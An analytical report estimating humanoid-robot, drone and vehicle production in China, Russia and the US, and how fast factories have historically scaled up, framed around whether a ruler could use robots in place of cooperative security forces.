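Ukraine's drone branch had 2.2% of the army's personnel when reports from July 2025 credited it with eliminating nearly a third of the Russian soldiers in Ukraine. Soldiers from other units made that possible by holding the front. Still, judging by these figures, a ruler willing to kill protesters might need far fewer cooperative people than one who wanted to arrest them. He could frighten a city's residents into staying indoors, but he might still be unable to govern the city.

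Russian FPV drones have hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The pilots can see their targets through the drone's camera until the moment of impact, so whether they spare civilians depends on them and their orders. A person still steers nearly every drone, which means pilots could refuse to attack a crowd, but a ruler would need to find only a few thousand who would obey.

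## How many robots, drones and vehicles factories make now

Factories worldwide will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026, or up to 100,000 if small educational models count. China's security forces employ about 4.5 million people, so building one humanoid for each of them would take 45 to 90 years at this rate. But China builds more than 30 million cars and trucks a year. A lack of buyers with work for humanoids seems to limit production more than a lack of factories does.

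### Yearly output by type of machine

Companies and analysts publish figures for production, shipments, sales and capacity, which are easy to confuse. Production counts the machines a factory finishes, shipments count those sent to customers, and capacity is the number a factory could build with enough orders and parts. The Hangzhou company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). These three numbers are within 10% of each other, but capacity can be much higher than output. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and claimed a capacity of more than 6,000 a year by December.

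The table lists the latest usable figure for each machine, along with the kind of figure it is. A "guess" is an estimate of scale, used where nobody publishes a count.

| Machine | World | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | over 38,000 shipped, January–September 2026 | over 40,000 built, January–June 2026 | prototypes | a few hundred or fewer shipped per leading maker, 2025 |
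| Four-legged robots | 30,000–60,000 sold (guess) | nearly 70% of world sales | very few (guess) | 1,000–3,000 (guess) |
| Industrial robots | 542,000 installed, 2024 | about 770,000 built, 2025 | low thousands installed (guess) | about 34,000 installed, 2024 |
| Civilian drones | 4–5 million (guess) | over 3.1 million delivered, 2023 | tens of thousands (guess) | tens of thousands (guess) |
| Military drones | about 8 million, 2025, mostly Russia and Ukraine (US Army claim) | capacity over 8 million small drones of all kinds (US Army claim) | over 1.5 million built, 2024 (official claim) | about 50,000 bought by the Army, 2025 |
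| Ground robots | tens of thousands, mostly in Ukraine (guess) | no published count | several thousand (guess) | hundreds (guess) |
| Cars and trucks | 92.5 million built, 2024 | 31.3 million built, 2024 | about 1 million built, 2024 | 10.6 million built, 2024 |

The two figures for humanoids come from different organisations, which evidently don't count the same machines. Taken together, they would mean that China built more humanoids in six months than the whole world shipped in nine months.

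Counts of industrial robots, the mechanical arms that weld and lift in factories, also conflict. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 installed worldwide in 2024. China's statistics office counted about 556,000 built in China that year, probably because it uses a wider definition. Chinese output rose 29.1% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026). If that pace holds, the official total for 2026 will be about a million. Few of these arms could do security work, because most are bolted to the floor, but their makers know how to build motors and gears that last for years.

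Global Times' *China's humanoid robot products exceed half of global total* reports that Chinese models make up nearly 70% of world sales of four-legged robots. The figure comes from China's industry ministry, which gives no total.

Apart from cars, drones are the only machines in the table that factories build by the million. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024, and in late 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said Russia and Ukraine were each making about 4 million a year. He thought China could make more than twice as many. Most military drones are single-use FPV drones, so making them is more like making ammunition than building up a fleet. A drone that patrols a city, by contrast, could fly hundreds of times.

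Russia doesn't publish its output of ground robots, so the guess in the table rests on Ukraine's inconsistent counts of those it has hit.

### Who counts as a humanoid

At least six organisations have published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than double the lowest.

| Who counted | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | Shipments worldwide |
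| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | Shipments from China |
| Chinese industry ministry | over 40,000 | Production in China |

Smart Analytics, Counterpoint Research and IDC are market research firms. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported Smart Analytics' figure, Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own, and ITHome's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026) reported IDC's. ChinaTechNews (2026) reported the Alliance's claim. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report that the Committee of 100, a Chinese industry group, presented its total at a robot conference in Beijing. C114's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026) attributes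 the ministry's figure to Ke Jixin, a vice-minister.

UBTECH's small robots probably explain most of the gap. The company reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the half-year, of which 15,202 were not full-size (HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026)). Counterpoint gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or about 970 robots, which is close to the 921 full-size robots the company sold. Adding the 15,202 smaller ones would raise Counterpoint's total to over 37,000 and IDC's to about 40,000.

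UBTECH has long sold educational robots small enough to stand on a desk, and the 15,202 probably include many of these. A robot that size can't open a door or staff a checkpoint, even if it has two arms and two legs.

The Alliance's count fits the same explanation. The Alliance includes full-size, medium and small robots, whether they walk or roll, and estimates sales partly from company announcements. UBTECH's 16,123 robots, about 10,000 from the Shanghai company AgiBot and at least 5,500 from Unitree add up to more than 31,000. This sum is a reconstruction of how the Alliance may have reached its count, because UBTECH published its results a week after the Alliance's claim appeared.

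Counterpoint's count includes Galbot, which makes wheeled robots, and AgiBot's range also has wheeled versions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Removing all of Galbot's machines would lower Counterpoint's total by only about 1,100. Most of the difference between Counterpoint's total and Smart Analytics' comes from the two largest makers. Counterpoint counts 9,700 robots from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree, while Smart Analytics counts 8,400 and 5,900.

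The Committee's figure may not be independent evidence. It matches the ministry's production figure from a month earlier, and the Committee's claim that China has 97% of the world market matches the share Smart Analytics had published ten days before. The Committee may have combined the two and reported the result as shipments. 廖 notes that the report didn't disclose its counting method.

Another possible cause is that trackers miss small makers. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint attributes 86% of shipments to five companies, which would leave only about 3,100 robots for the rest of the industry. Some counts also leave robots out on purpose, such as Morgan Stanley's forecast, which excludes prototypes, trial units and robots that makers keep for themselves, according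 to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

The trackers also disagreed about 2025, but by a smaller margin. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments worldwide. Robotics and Automation News (2026) cites Counterpoint's estimate of 16,000 installations, and CGTN (2026) gives IDC's figure of about 18,000. The ministry put Chinese production alone at about 20,000.

A fair range for the first half of 2026 is therefore 19,000 to 25,000 robots large enough to be useful in security work. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the first three quarters to over 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). One more quarter at that rate would bring the year's total to about 54,000. Smart Analytics expects around 60,000, and the ministry expects China to build more than 100,000. A central estimate of 60,000 a year seems reasonable,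 with a low case of 50,000 and a high case of 100,000.

Even the low case overstates the number of usable robots if the work requires an adult-sized body. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of AgiBot's roughly 5,200 shipments in 2025 were full-size. If a quarter of all humanoids are full-size, as at AgiBot, factories will ship about 15,000 full-size robots in 2026.

### How many of them do useful work

More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to shows, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint. About 19% went to service and guidance (such as greeting visitors), 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. IDC, which uses slightly different categories, puts the share for research and education, performances and government data centres at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025.

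Smart Analytics, on the other hand, says that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70%, most likely because it counts anyone who makes money from a robot as a commercial customer. Counterpoint notes that Chinese entertainment companies rent out many of AgiBot's X2 robots for performances, so one firm could count these robots as commercial and another as entertainment. Counterpoint's and IDC's categories are more useful for estimating how much labour robots replace.

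Based on Counterpoint's shares, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. Few are likely to be doing a worker's full job. Counterpoint still described these uses as proofs of concept in December, and 廖 describes UBTECH's robots handling and inspecting parts on trial production lines. UDN's *大陸人形機器人占全球出貨逾97% 智元超車宇樹登市占第一* (2026) reports that few humanoids are in real commercial or production use. The number doing regular, useful work is probably in the low thousands, although nobody has counted them.

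Guiding visitors is the closest of these uses to what police robots do in Hangzhou, and it is growing fastest. It requires some of the skills needed to direct a crowd. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. UBTECH's share of shipments rose to 19.8% in the third quarter, or about 3,200 robots, helped by a lifelike model for reception desks and exhibitions.

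Shops may be a better test of whether humanoids can staff a guard post, because both require robots to run all day. Galbot's robots are now part of daily operations in pharmacies, and according to ITHome's report on Counterpoint's data, running all day exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. Emergency work is still at the demonstration stage. Tao and Zhang describe a firefighting humanoid at an exhibition booth that shut a gas valve and aimed an extinguisher without remote control.

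People guide data-collection robots through tasks thousands of times, and developers use the recordings to train software that might eventually control other robots. In the fleet formula, these robots replace no hours today, but they may raise the output per hour of future machines.

### What limits output today

Demand currently seems to be the main limit on production. AgiBot says it builds robots to match orders and doesn't build up large stocks to inflate its production figures. UBTECH sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, less than a third of what it could have built in that time at the capacity it claimed at the end of 2025. It has since raised its 2026 target for one full-size series to 5,000, so it expects to use much more of its capacity soon.

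Funding is also plentiful. Chinese companies working on robots and their control software raised 93.5 billion yuan, about $14 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *116,000 New Enterprises Added in First Half* (2026). That is about 19 times IDC's figure for global spending on humanoids in the same period, though the funding also covers other kinds of robot.

If a government ordered a million humanoids, the supply of parts would limit production. The hardest parts to make are the actuators, which move the joints. Each one combines a motor with gears or a screw, sensors and control electronics. The version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid that engineers have studied most has 28 actuators, not counting those in the hands. Half of them rotate a joint, using precision gears called reducers to turn the motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The other half push and pull in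 a straight line, and many of these use a planetary roller screw, which converts the motor's rotation into linear motion with threaded rollers around a shaft.

The next table gives approximate quantities for a full-size humanoid. China's shares of magnets and batteries are fairly well established, but the other shares are guesses.

| Part | Per full-size humanoid | China's share of world output | What could hold up a large order |
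|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 20–30, plus hands | over half (guess) | The gears and screws inside them |
| Precision reducers | about 14 | a quarter to a half (guess) | Japanese firms lead in quality |
| Planetary roller screws | up to 14 | under a quarter, rising (guess) | Slow grinding on costly machines |
| Rare-earth magnets | 2–4 kg | over 90% | Chinese export licences |
| Battery cells | about 2 kWh | about 80% | Very little |
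| Main processor | 1–2 | small for the most powerful chips (guess) | American designs made in Taiwan |

Gears and screws are the hardest parts to scale up. A million humanoids with 14 reducers each, the gears used in their joints, would need 14 million reducers. The 770,000 industrial robots China made in 2025 needed at most 4.6 million, assuming six joints each. The threads of roller screws must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, and most of the machines that grind them come from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Gasgoo reports steady progress in making reducers, screws and sensors in China. Smaller robots can avoid much of the problem by using simpler gears, which is one reason companies can already build them by the thousand.

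Batteries, by contrast, won't limit how many robots factories can build, although they do limit uptime. A million humanoids with 2 kWh batteries would need 2 gigawatt-hours, about 0.2% of the world's yearly output of lithium-ion cells. Xinhua reports that Chinese battery production grew by 39.5% in the first nine months of 2026.

Magnets are plentiful in China, but politics could disrupt the supply to other countries. A million humanoids with 3 kg of magnets each would use 3,000 tonnes, a little over 1% of world production. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed government licences for some rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the rules had affected Optimus. A plant in Texas designed to make about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year at first could supply more than 300,000 humanoids a year, but carmakers and weapons factories want the same magnets.

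Chips are China's weak point, because many Chinese humanoids use processors from the American company Nvidia, made in Taiwan. The Committee of 100 says that China can now make everything from key chips to complete robots. But Chinese chips may be slower or use more power, and a slower chip could reduce how much work each robot does in an hour. A million robots need only one or two million processors, while phone makers buy more than a billion a year.

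### The American import ban of July 2026

In late July 2026 the United States banned imports of new humanoid and four-legged robots, and some related components, from China. UDN reports that the US government cited national security and the risk of cyberattacks, and said the products could endanger critical American AI infrastructure.

The description covers only two body types, so Chinese industrial arms and wheeled machines would be exempt unless they count as humanoids or another rule covers them. Galbot's two-armed wheeled robots are a borderline case.

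"New" could mean any robot that enters the country from now on, or only models that regulators have not yet approved. American drone rules suggest the second reading. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models but let shops keep selling models it had already approved. If the robot ban works the same way, Unitree's existing models could stay on sale for years.

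The ban's effect depends even more on which components it covers. If it covers only cameras, radios and control computers, American companies can still build robots around Chinese motors and magnets. A ban on actuators would hurt them badly. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that an Optimus built without Chinese parts would cost about $131,000 instead of $46,000.

American makers cannot quickly replace Chinese imports. Manufacturers outside China shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in total in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics. Omdia found that Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The ban will probably leave the United States with fewer robots in the short run. By protecting American makers from cheaper competitors, it may eventually produce a larger domestic industry, which a government would want before relying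 on robots for security.

### What Russia can build without Chinese parts

Russia can build military drones by the million only because China sells it the parts. It makes airframes, explosives and software and assembles the drones, but it imports most of the small motors, batteries, cameras and electronics. Ukrainian intelligence officials said in 2025 that about 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones came from China. They have an interest in drawing attention to Chinese support, but their claim is consistent with what investigators find in wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's only large optical fibre factory, in Saransk, so the cable for unjammable drones must now come mostly from China as well.

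A sudden loss of suppliers can cut car production sharply. Russia built about 1.57 million vehicles in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine, Western companies left and stopped sending parts, and output fell to about 610,000 in 2022. The country's largest carmaker kept its cheapest model in production by leaving out airbags and anti-lock brakes. Output recovered to about a million by 2024, helped greatly by Chinese parts and kits.

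A similar cut-off from China would probably hurt robot production more than car production, because robots have no part as dispensable as a car's airbags. Russia could still make tracked and wheeled ground robots with simple motors, remote control and parts from cars or farm machinery, perhaps thousands a year. A plausible guess is that its output of small drones would fall to a tenth of the present level, at least until new factories opened.

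Russia could perhaps build a few hundred humanoids a year by hand, but it has no mass production of precision reducers, small high-performance motors or advanced chips. A Russian "robot dog" with a grenade launcher, shown at an arms fair in 2022, was a Chinese model under a black cloth cover. In November 2025 a Russian company presented a humanoid called AIdol in Moscow, where it fell over on stage. The company said that about three quarters of the robot's components were Russian.

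Russia doesn't need to make these parts as long as China keeps selling them. But its ruler would then depend on China for his robots' spare parts, instead of depending on his officers to obey him.

### Robots and cars by mass

Carmaking shows how much machinery a country's industry can produce. Chinese factories built 3.045 million vehicles in October 2026, according to ITHome's *国家统计局：10 月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长 26%，新能源汽车产量增长 17.1%*. That is about 4,100 an hour around the clock. If the average humanoid weighs 45 kg, 60,000 of them weigh 2,700 tonnes, as much as 1,800 cars at 1.5 tonnes each. Chinese factories build that many vehicles in less than half an hour.

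The vehicles China made in 2024 weighed about 47 million tonnes. One percent of that mass would be enough to make 7.8 million humanoids of 60 kg, more than one for each member of its security forces. Even Russia's million vehicles weigh as much as 25 million humanoids. A shortage of steel, aluminium or plastic will clearly not prevent any of the three countries from building a robot force.

But a machine's mass is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. Much of a car consists of large steel pieces that a press stamps out in seconds. The 7.8 million humanoids would need about 220 million actuators with precision gears or screws, which a press can't make. Carmakers have experience with batteries, electric motors and assembly lines, so some of their factories could switch to making robots after buying different machines.

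Price is a better guide than mass to the effort of making robots. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply an average price of about $30,000 per humanoid, or $660 per kilogram, compared with about $17 per kilogram for a $25,000 car. The world's humanoids amount to less than 0.01% of Chinese vehicle production by mass, but about 0.2% by value. Full-size robots cost more. UBTECH received about 640,000 yuan ($96,000) for each one it sold in the first half of the year.

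These prices overstate what robots would cost in large numbers, because makers now spread their research and factory costs over only a few thousand machines. UBTECH's revenue per full-size robot was already about 16% lower in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. The difficulty of building a humanoid force therefore lies somewhere between what the two comparisons suggest. A country that builds millions of cars won't benefit much from that capacity until it learns to make gears and screws at the same scale.

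## How fast factories have scaled up in the past

In the fastest well-documented cases, factories tripled their output of a complicated machine each year for two or three years before growth slowed. American aircraft makers came close to this in the Second World War, and humanoid robot makers are doing it now from a very low base. Electric-car makers increased output more slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 a year, but kept that up for around a decade.

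The ramp-up rate is the factor by which yearly production grows from one year to the next. Small differences in this rate soon matter more than uncertainty about current output. If an industry makes 60,000 robots this year, its yearly output in five years would be about 460,000 at a rate of 1.5, and 14.6 million at a rate of three.

### American military aircraft, 1939–1944

The United States built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The chapter also gives output by weight, which is the better measure because the average American plane roughly tripled in weight between 1941 and 1944.

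| Year | Aircraft | Growth factor | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 2.8 | 25 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 315 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 759 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101 | 1.5 |

The number of aircraft built annually grew by an average factor of 2.1 a year over five years. Starting from the lower 1939 figure of 921 warplanes in Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* would raise the average to 2.5. The low figure for 1944 doesn't show that factories had reached their limit, because the government cut its requirements after production peaked in March of that year.

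The US wartime aircraft programme had advantages that a robot programme might lack. The country spent about $45 billion on it, a quarter of its munitions spending, and could draw on the world's largest car industry. British and French orders had also begun to pay for new factories before the United States entered the war. Even so, output fell about 20% short of President Roosevelt's target of 60,000 aircraft for 1942 and about 31% short of his target of 125,000 for 1943.

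Aircraft output grew much more slowly in other countries during the same war. From 1939 to 1944, it rose by an average of about 40% a year in Germany and Japan and 30% in Britain. All three started with two to four times the American volume, and bombing disrupted German and Japanese factories, which may partly explain the slower growth. But these countries were also fighting for survival, so giving production wartime priority is evidently not enough to double output every year.

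Factories took longer to produce new designs than to make more copies of existing ones. Five American combat planes whose design began after 1938 took an average of about three years to go from the start of design to the 500th delivery, and six earlier planes took an average of four and a quarter years. If today's humanoids prove unsuitable for security work, a government would face a similar delay before it could mass-produce a better model.

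### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the closest wartime parallel to a carmaker switching to robots. Ford planned to build B-24 heavy bombers there on a moving line, as it built cars, and its production chief promised one an hour. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and finished the first bomber on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months later, according to *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and its workers' housing.

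The military accepted 24 bombers from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, gives 56 for 1942, perhaps because it includes planes that the military had not yet accepted. With either figure, the growth factor for 1943 is very large but isn't a useful measure, because the plant had barely opened in 1942.

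Ford's plant built 37 bombers in January 1943 and 146 in April, but it was still missing its schedules in August, when the Army Air Forces confronted the company about them. In April 1944 it built 453, or one every 62 minutes of working time. Monthly output thus grew twelvefold in 15 months, or about sevenfold a year.

Ford needed almost three years from breaking ground at Willow Run to reach full output. When the car industry first joined the aircraft programme, Time reported that new plants would take at least a year, and perhaps 18 months, to build, equip and staff for mass production. Willow Run took that long to produce its first plane. By the time Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month, the government wanted the larger B-29 and cut the order.

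Experienced firms sometimes did better. Douglas was already making the C-47, a transport plane based on a pre-war airliner, when it opened a plant in Oklahoma City. The plant delivered 465 planes in 1943 and 3,363 in 1944. Bell's new plant in Atlanta, which made the far more complicated B-29, delivered four in 1943 and 201 in 1944. A proven design and an experienced manufacturer seem to have mattered more than Ford's skill in mass production.

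### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine built several thousand drones in 2022, about 300,000 in 2023 and about 2.2 million in 2024, according to official statements. The American army secretary estimated Ukraine's 2025 output at about 4 million. On these figures, output grew about sevenfold in 2024 and 1.8-fold in 2025. Russia's output grew similarly. President Putin gave figures of about 140,000 drones for 2023 and over 1.5 million for 2024, and the American estimate for 2025 was again about 4 million.

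These series are rough. Governments sometimes count the drones they buy and sometimes those that factories build, and the 2022 total leaves out many that volunteers assembled at home. Both governments also tend to announce large numbers. But the growth factor falls so steeply that quite large errors in the data would not change the downward trend.

Most of these machines are small FPV drones. A workshop can assemble them with soldering irons, 3D printers and motors bought from China, so the industry can grow by opening more workshops, without spending years building one large factory. Ukraine went from a handful of drone makers to several hundred. But the figures mostly measure growth in assembly, because Chinese factories already made motors, cameras and batteries in vast numbers for other customers. Humanoid makers can't buy millions of precision gears and roller screws in the same way.

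### Electric cars

Electric cars are a better guide to how fast production of a complicated product can grow in peacetime. The table lists Tesla's deliveries and Chinese manufacturers' sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

| Year | Tesla | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,000 | 75,000 |
| 2015 | 51,000 | 331,000 |
| 2016 | 76,000 | 507,000 |
| 2017 | 103,000 | 777,000 |
| 2018 | 245,000 | 1.26 million |
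| 2019 | 368,000 | 1.21 million |
| 2020 | 500,000 | 1.37 million |
| 2021 | 936,000 | 3.52 million |
| 2022 | 1.31 million | 6.89 million |
| 2023 | 1.81 million | 9.50 million |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 12.87 million |
| 2025 | 1.64 million | 16.49 million |

Tesla's deliveries grew by an average factor of 1.6 a year until 2023, and then fell. China's electric vehicle sales also grew by an average factor of about 1.6 a year over eleven years, although they fell in 2019 after the government cut subsidies. Without the jump in 2015, China's average would be 1.5.

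Tesla's best year was 2018, when deliveries grew by a factor of 2.4 as Model 3 production increased. Elon Musk had expected the company to build 20,000 Model 3s in December 2017, but it built only 2,425 in the whole last quarter of that year. Production reached 5,000 a week, close to the original monthly target, in the middle of 2018, after an expensive delay of about six months.

These firms had to win customers, which a state buying robots for itself would not have to do. But humanoids have no established market, whereas electric cars replaced a product that people already wanted, and their makers could use existing roads, dealers and many existing suppliers.

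### Humanoid robots and AgiBot's steady output

World shipments of humanoid robots rose about sixfold, from about 3,000 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, according to IDC. They will probably reach about 60,000 in 2026, a little over three times the 2025 total. Chinese official media give a consistent figure for 2025. Global Times reports that Chinese firms shipped 14,400 humanoids that year, roughly 80% of the world total.

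AgiBot, the largest maker, sped up production within those years. It built six prototypes in 2023, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). In a March statement, AGIBOT (2026) said it had taken nearly two years to build the first 1,000 robots, about a year to go from 1,000 to 5,000, and three months to go from 5,000 to 10,000.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the previous one | Robots a day |
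|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | around the start of 2025 | nearly two years | 1–2 |
| 5,000th | around the end of 2025 | about a year | 11 |
| 10,000th | 30 March 2026 | three months | about 55 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 90 days | 56 |
| 20,000th | 24 September 2026 | 88 days | 57 |

AgiBot's output jumped about fivefold around the start of 2026 and has since been steady at roughly 5,000 robots a quarter. When the 15,000th robot left the line, AGIBOT (2026) claimed to have "further extended this acceleration", but that batch of 5,000 took just under three months, the same as the previous one, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). The next 5,000 took 88 days.

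AgiBot's dates are broadly reliable, though they could be off by a week or two because the company chooses which robot to celebrate and when. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* also places the 20,000th robot in September, and the 9,700 robots AgiBot shipped in the first half of the year match its production of about 10,000.

A yearly growth rate would hide this plateau. AgiBot shipped about 5,200 robots in 2025 and, at its current pace, will ship about 20,000 in 2026, almost four times as many. A forecaster who assumed the same growth rate for 2027 would expect nearly 80,000 robots, while the current pace would yield about 20,000.

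AgiBot's output may be flat for reasons other than factory capacity. The company builds to order, so it may lack customers. It may also have moved towards larger models that take more work to build. The rest of the industry has kept growing. On Counterpoint's figures, all other makers together shipped about 6,000 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 and, assuming AgiBot shipped 5,000, about 11,000 in the third quarter.

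Production of simpler robots can scale faster. The Chinese company PrimeBOT says it doubled its total output of a consumer "personal robot" from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). That is over 350 a day, six times AgiBot's rate. The figure may reflect the timing of two announcements more than the speed of the production line. The robot is also made for homes, shops and classrooms, and would be of little use at a checkpoint.

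### What Tesla promised for Optimus

In January 2025 Musk said Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year and expected several thousand to be doing useful work by year's end. In March he lowered the 2025 goal to at least 5,000 and set a goal of about 50,000 for 2026. Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, by Omdia's count.

Tesla hasn't published a production total, but Xataka, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company has sent about 1,000 Optimus robots to its own factories. Even if Tesla had built all of them in 2025, it would have missed its lower target by 80%. Its goal for 2026 was about as many robots as the world is likely to ship that year.

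Tesla had money, engineers and experience of mass production, but it lacked a finished design. It reworked the robot during 2025, and Musk has described the hand and forearm as especially difficult. The company may still reach its targets some years late, as it did with cars. In 2016 it aimed to build 500,000 cars in 2018. It built about 255,000 that year and passed 500,000 in 2020.

### The cases compared

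| Case | Starting volume | Average growth factor per year | How long it lasted | Last growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by number | 2,141 in 1939 | 2.1 | 5 years | 1.1 |
| US military aircraft, by weight | 25 million pounds in 1940 | 2.6 | 4 years | 1.5 |
| German military aircraft | 8,295 in 1939 | 1.4 | 5 years | 1.6 |
| British military aircraft | 7,940 in 1939 | 1.3 | 5 years | 1.0 |
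| Willow Run bombers | 37 a month in January 1943 | 7 | 15 months | order cut |
| Ukrainian drones | 300,000 in 2023 | 3.7 | 2 years | 1.8 |
| Tesla cars | 32,000 in 2014 | 1.6 | 9 years | 1.4, then a decline |
| Chinese electric cars | 75,000 in 2014 | 1.6 | 11 years | 1.3 |
| Humanoids worldwide | 3,000 in 2024 | 4.5 | 2 years so far | 3.3 |
| AgiBot robots | about 4,000 in 2025 | 5 | a single jump | 1.0 |

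Most of these cases, such as American bombers and Chinese electric cars, are here because they succeeded. Few people collect production figures for machines that sold poorly. SoftBank launched Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, in Japan in 2014 and paused production in 2020 because demand was weak, after about 27,000 had been built. An observer in 2015 could have predicted rapid growth for Pepper with the same reasoning that people now apply to AgiBot.

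The choice of years adds to the bias, because a series that starts just before a boom and ends at its peak shows a higher growth rate than any planner could have counted on. The averages in the table are therefore closer to an upper estimate for a randomly chosen industry than to a typical result.

### Why growth slows as volume rises

Part of the slowdown is arithmetic, since a constant growth factor requires a larger increase each year. American factories added about 13,000 aircraft to their yearly output in 1941, 28,000 in 1942 and 38,000 in 1943, but the growth factor still fell from 3.2 to 1.8. Tripling output in 1943 would have required adding about 96,000 aircraft, twice the previous year's output.

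Tooling is usually an early obstacle. A small manufacturer can add a shift or use idle machines, but a large one has to order new machines from suppliers who are themselves short of capacity. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes tooling as an especially serious problem for any firm new to a complicated military product. Martin's bomber plant in Omaha was due to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had only half its machine tools by then. Such shortages lasted until the end of that year. Makers of roller screws would face similar shortages because they depend on specialised grinding machines.

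Suppliers of materials and parts limit a growing industry once it takes most of what they make. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the American official in charge of army aviation, warned that the aircraft programme would need more than 80% of the country's aluminium. At that share, aircraft output could grow little faster than aluminium output.

Precision reducers could be the equivalent bottleneck for humanoids. About 330,000 full-size humanoids would need as many reducers as all the industrial robots China built in 2025. If humanoid output tripled every year from 15,000 in 2026, it would reach 330,000 a year in less than three years. From then on, reducer factories would have to expand at nearly the same pace as humanoid output.

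The supply of trained people grows more slowly than the supply of machines. The five leading American airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 each at the end of 1943. Few managers had run anything so large. Turnover was so high that in 1942 the industry had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 it added. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed delays mainly on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a shortage of materials.

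Factories need less labour per unit as they gain experience. A B-24 built in San Diego took 24,800 hours of labour in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. At Willow Run, the workforce peaked at 42,506 in June 1943 and had fallen by a third a year later, although monthly output was far higher. Factories can therefore keep increasing output for a while after they stop hiring, but each further saving in labour is harder to find.

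Design changes interrupt production. Ford's B-24 line depended on a fixed design, and every change meant altering expensive tools. The Army Air Forces eventually let factories build standard models and sent the finished planes to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Makers can improve a robot's software without changing the production line, but changing its hands or joints means changing the line too. Designs would change more often if opponents kept finding new ways to disable the machines, as both sides do in Ukraine.

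Pressure for high production totals can also reduce the number of machines that work. The Air Corps bought too few spare parts before the war, and by the summer of 1941 it was stripping about a fifth of its new planes for parts. A robot programme judged by the number of units delivered could easily make the same mistake.

### Three rates for later calculation

At the slow rate, output grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for ten years. This is slightly below the 1.6 for electric cars, to allow for the bias towards successes in the historical examples, and slightly above the wartime averages for Germany and Japan. It suits a peacetime industry that grows with civilian demand.

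In the middle case, production doubles each year for five years, which is close to the American average for aircraft. This assumes either that the state gives robots high priority or that businesses find a great deal of profitable work for them. In the fast case, production triples each year for three years. American aircraft production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 1939 to 1942, and humanoid shipments are now slightly more than tripling each year. In both cases, production then grows by 50% a year.

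| Rate | Growth factor | Output in 2029 | Output in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.5 throughout | 200,000 | 460,000 |
| Middle | 2 for five years | 480,000 | 1.9 million |
| Fast | 3 for three years, then 1.5 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million |

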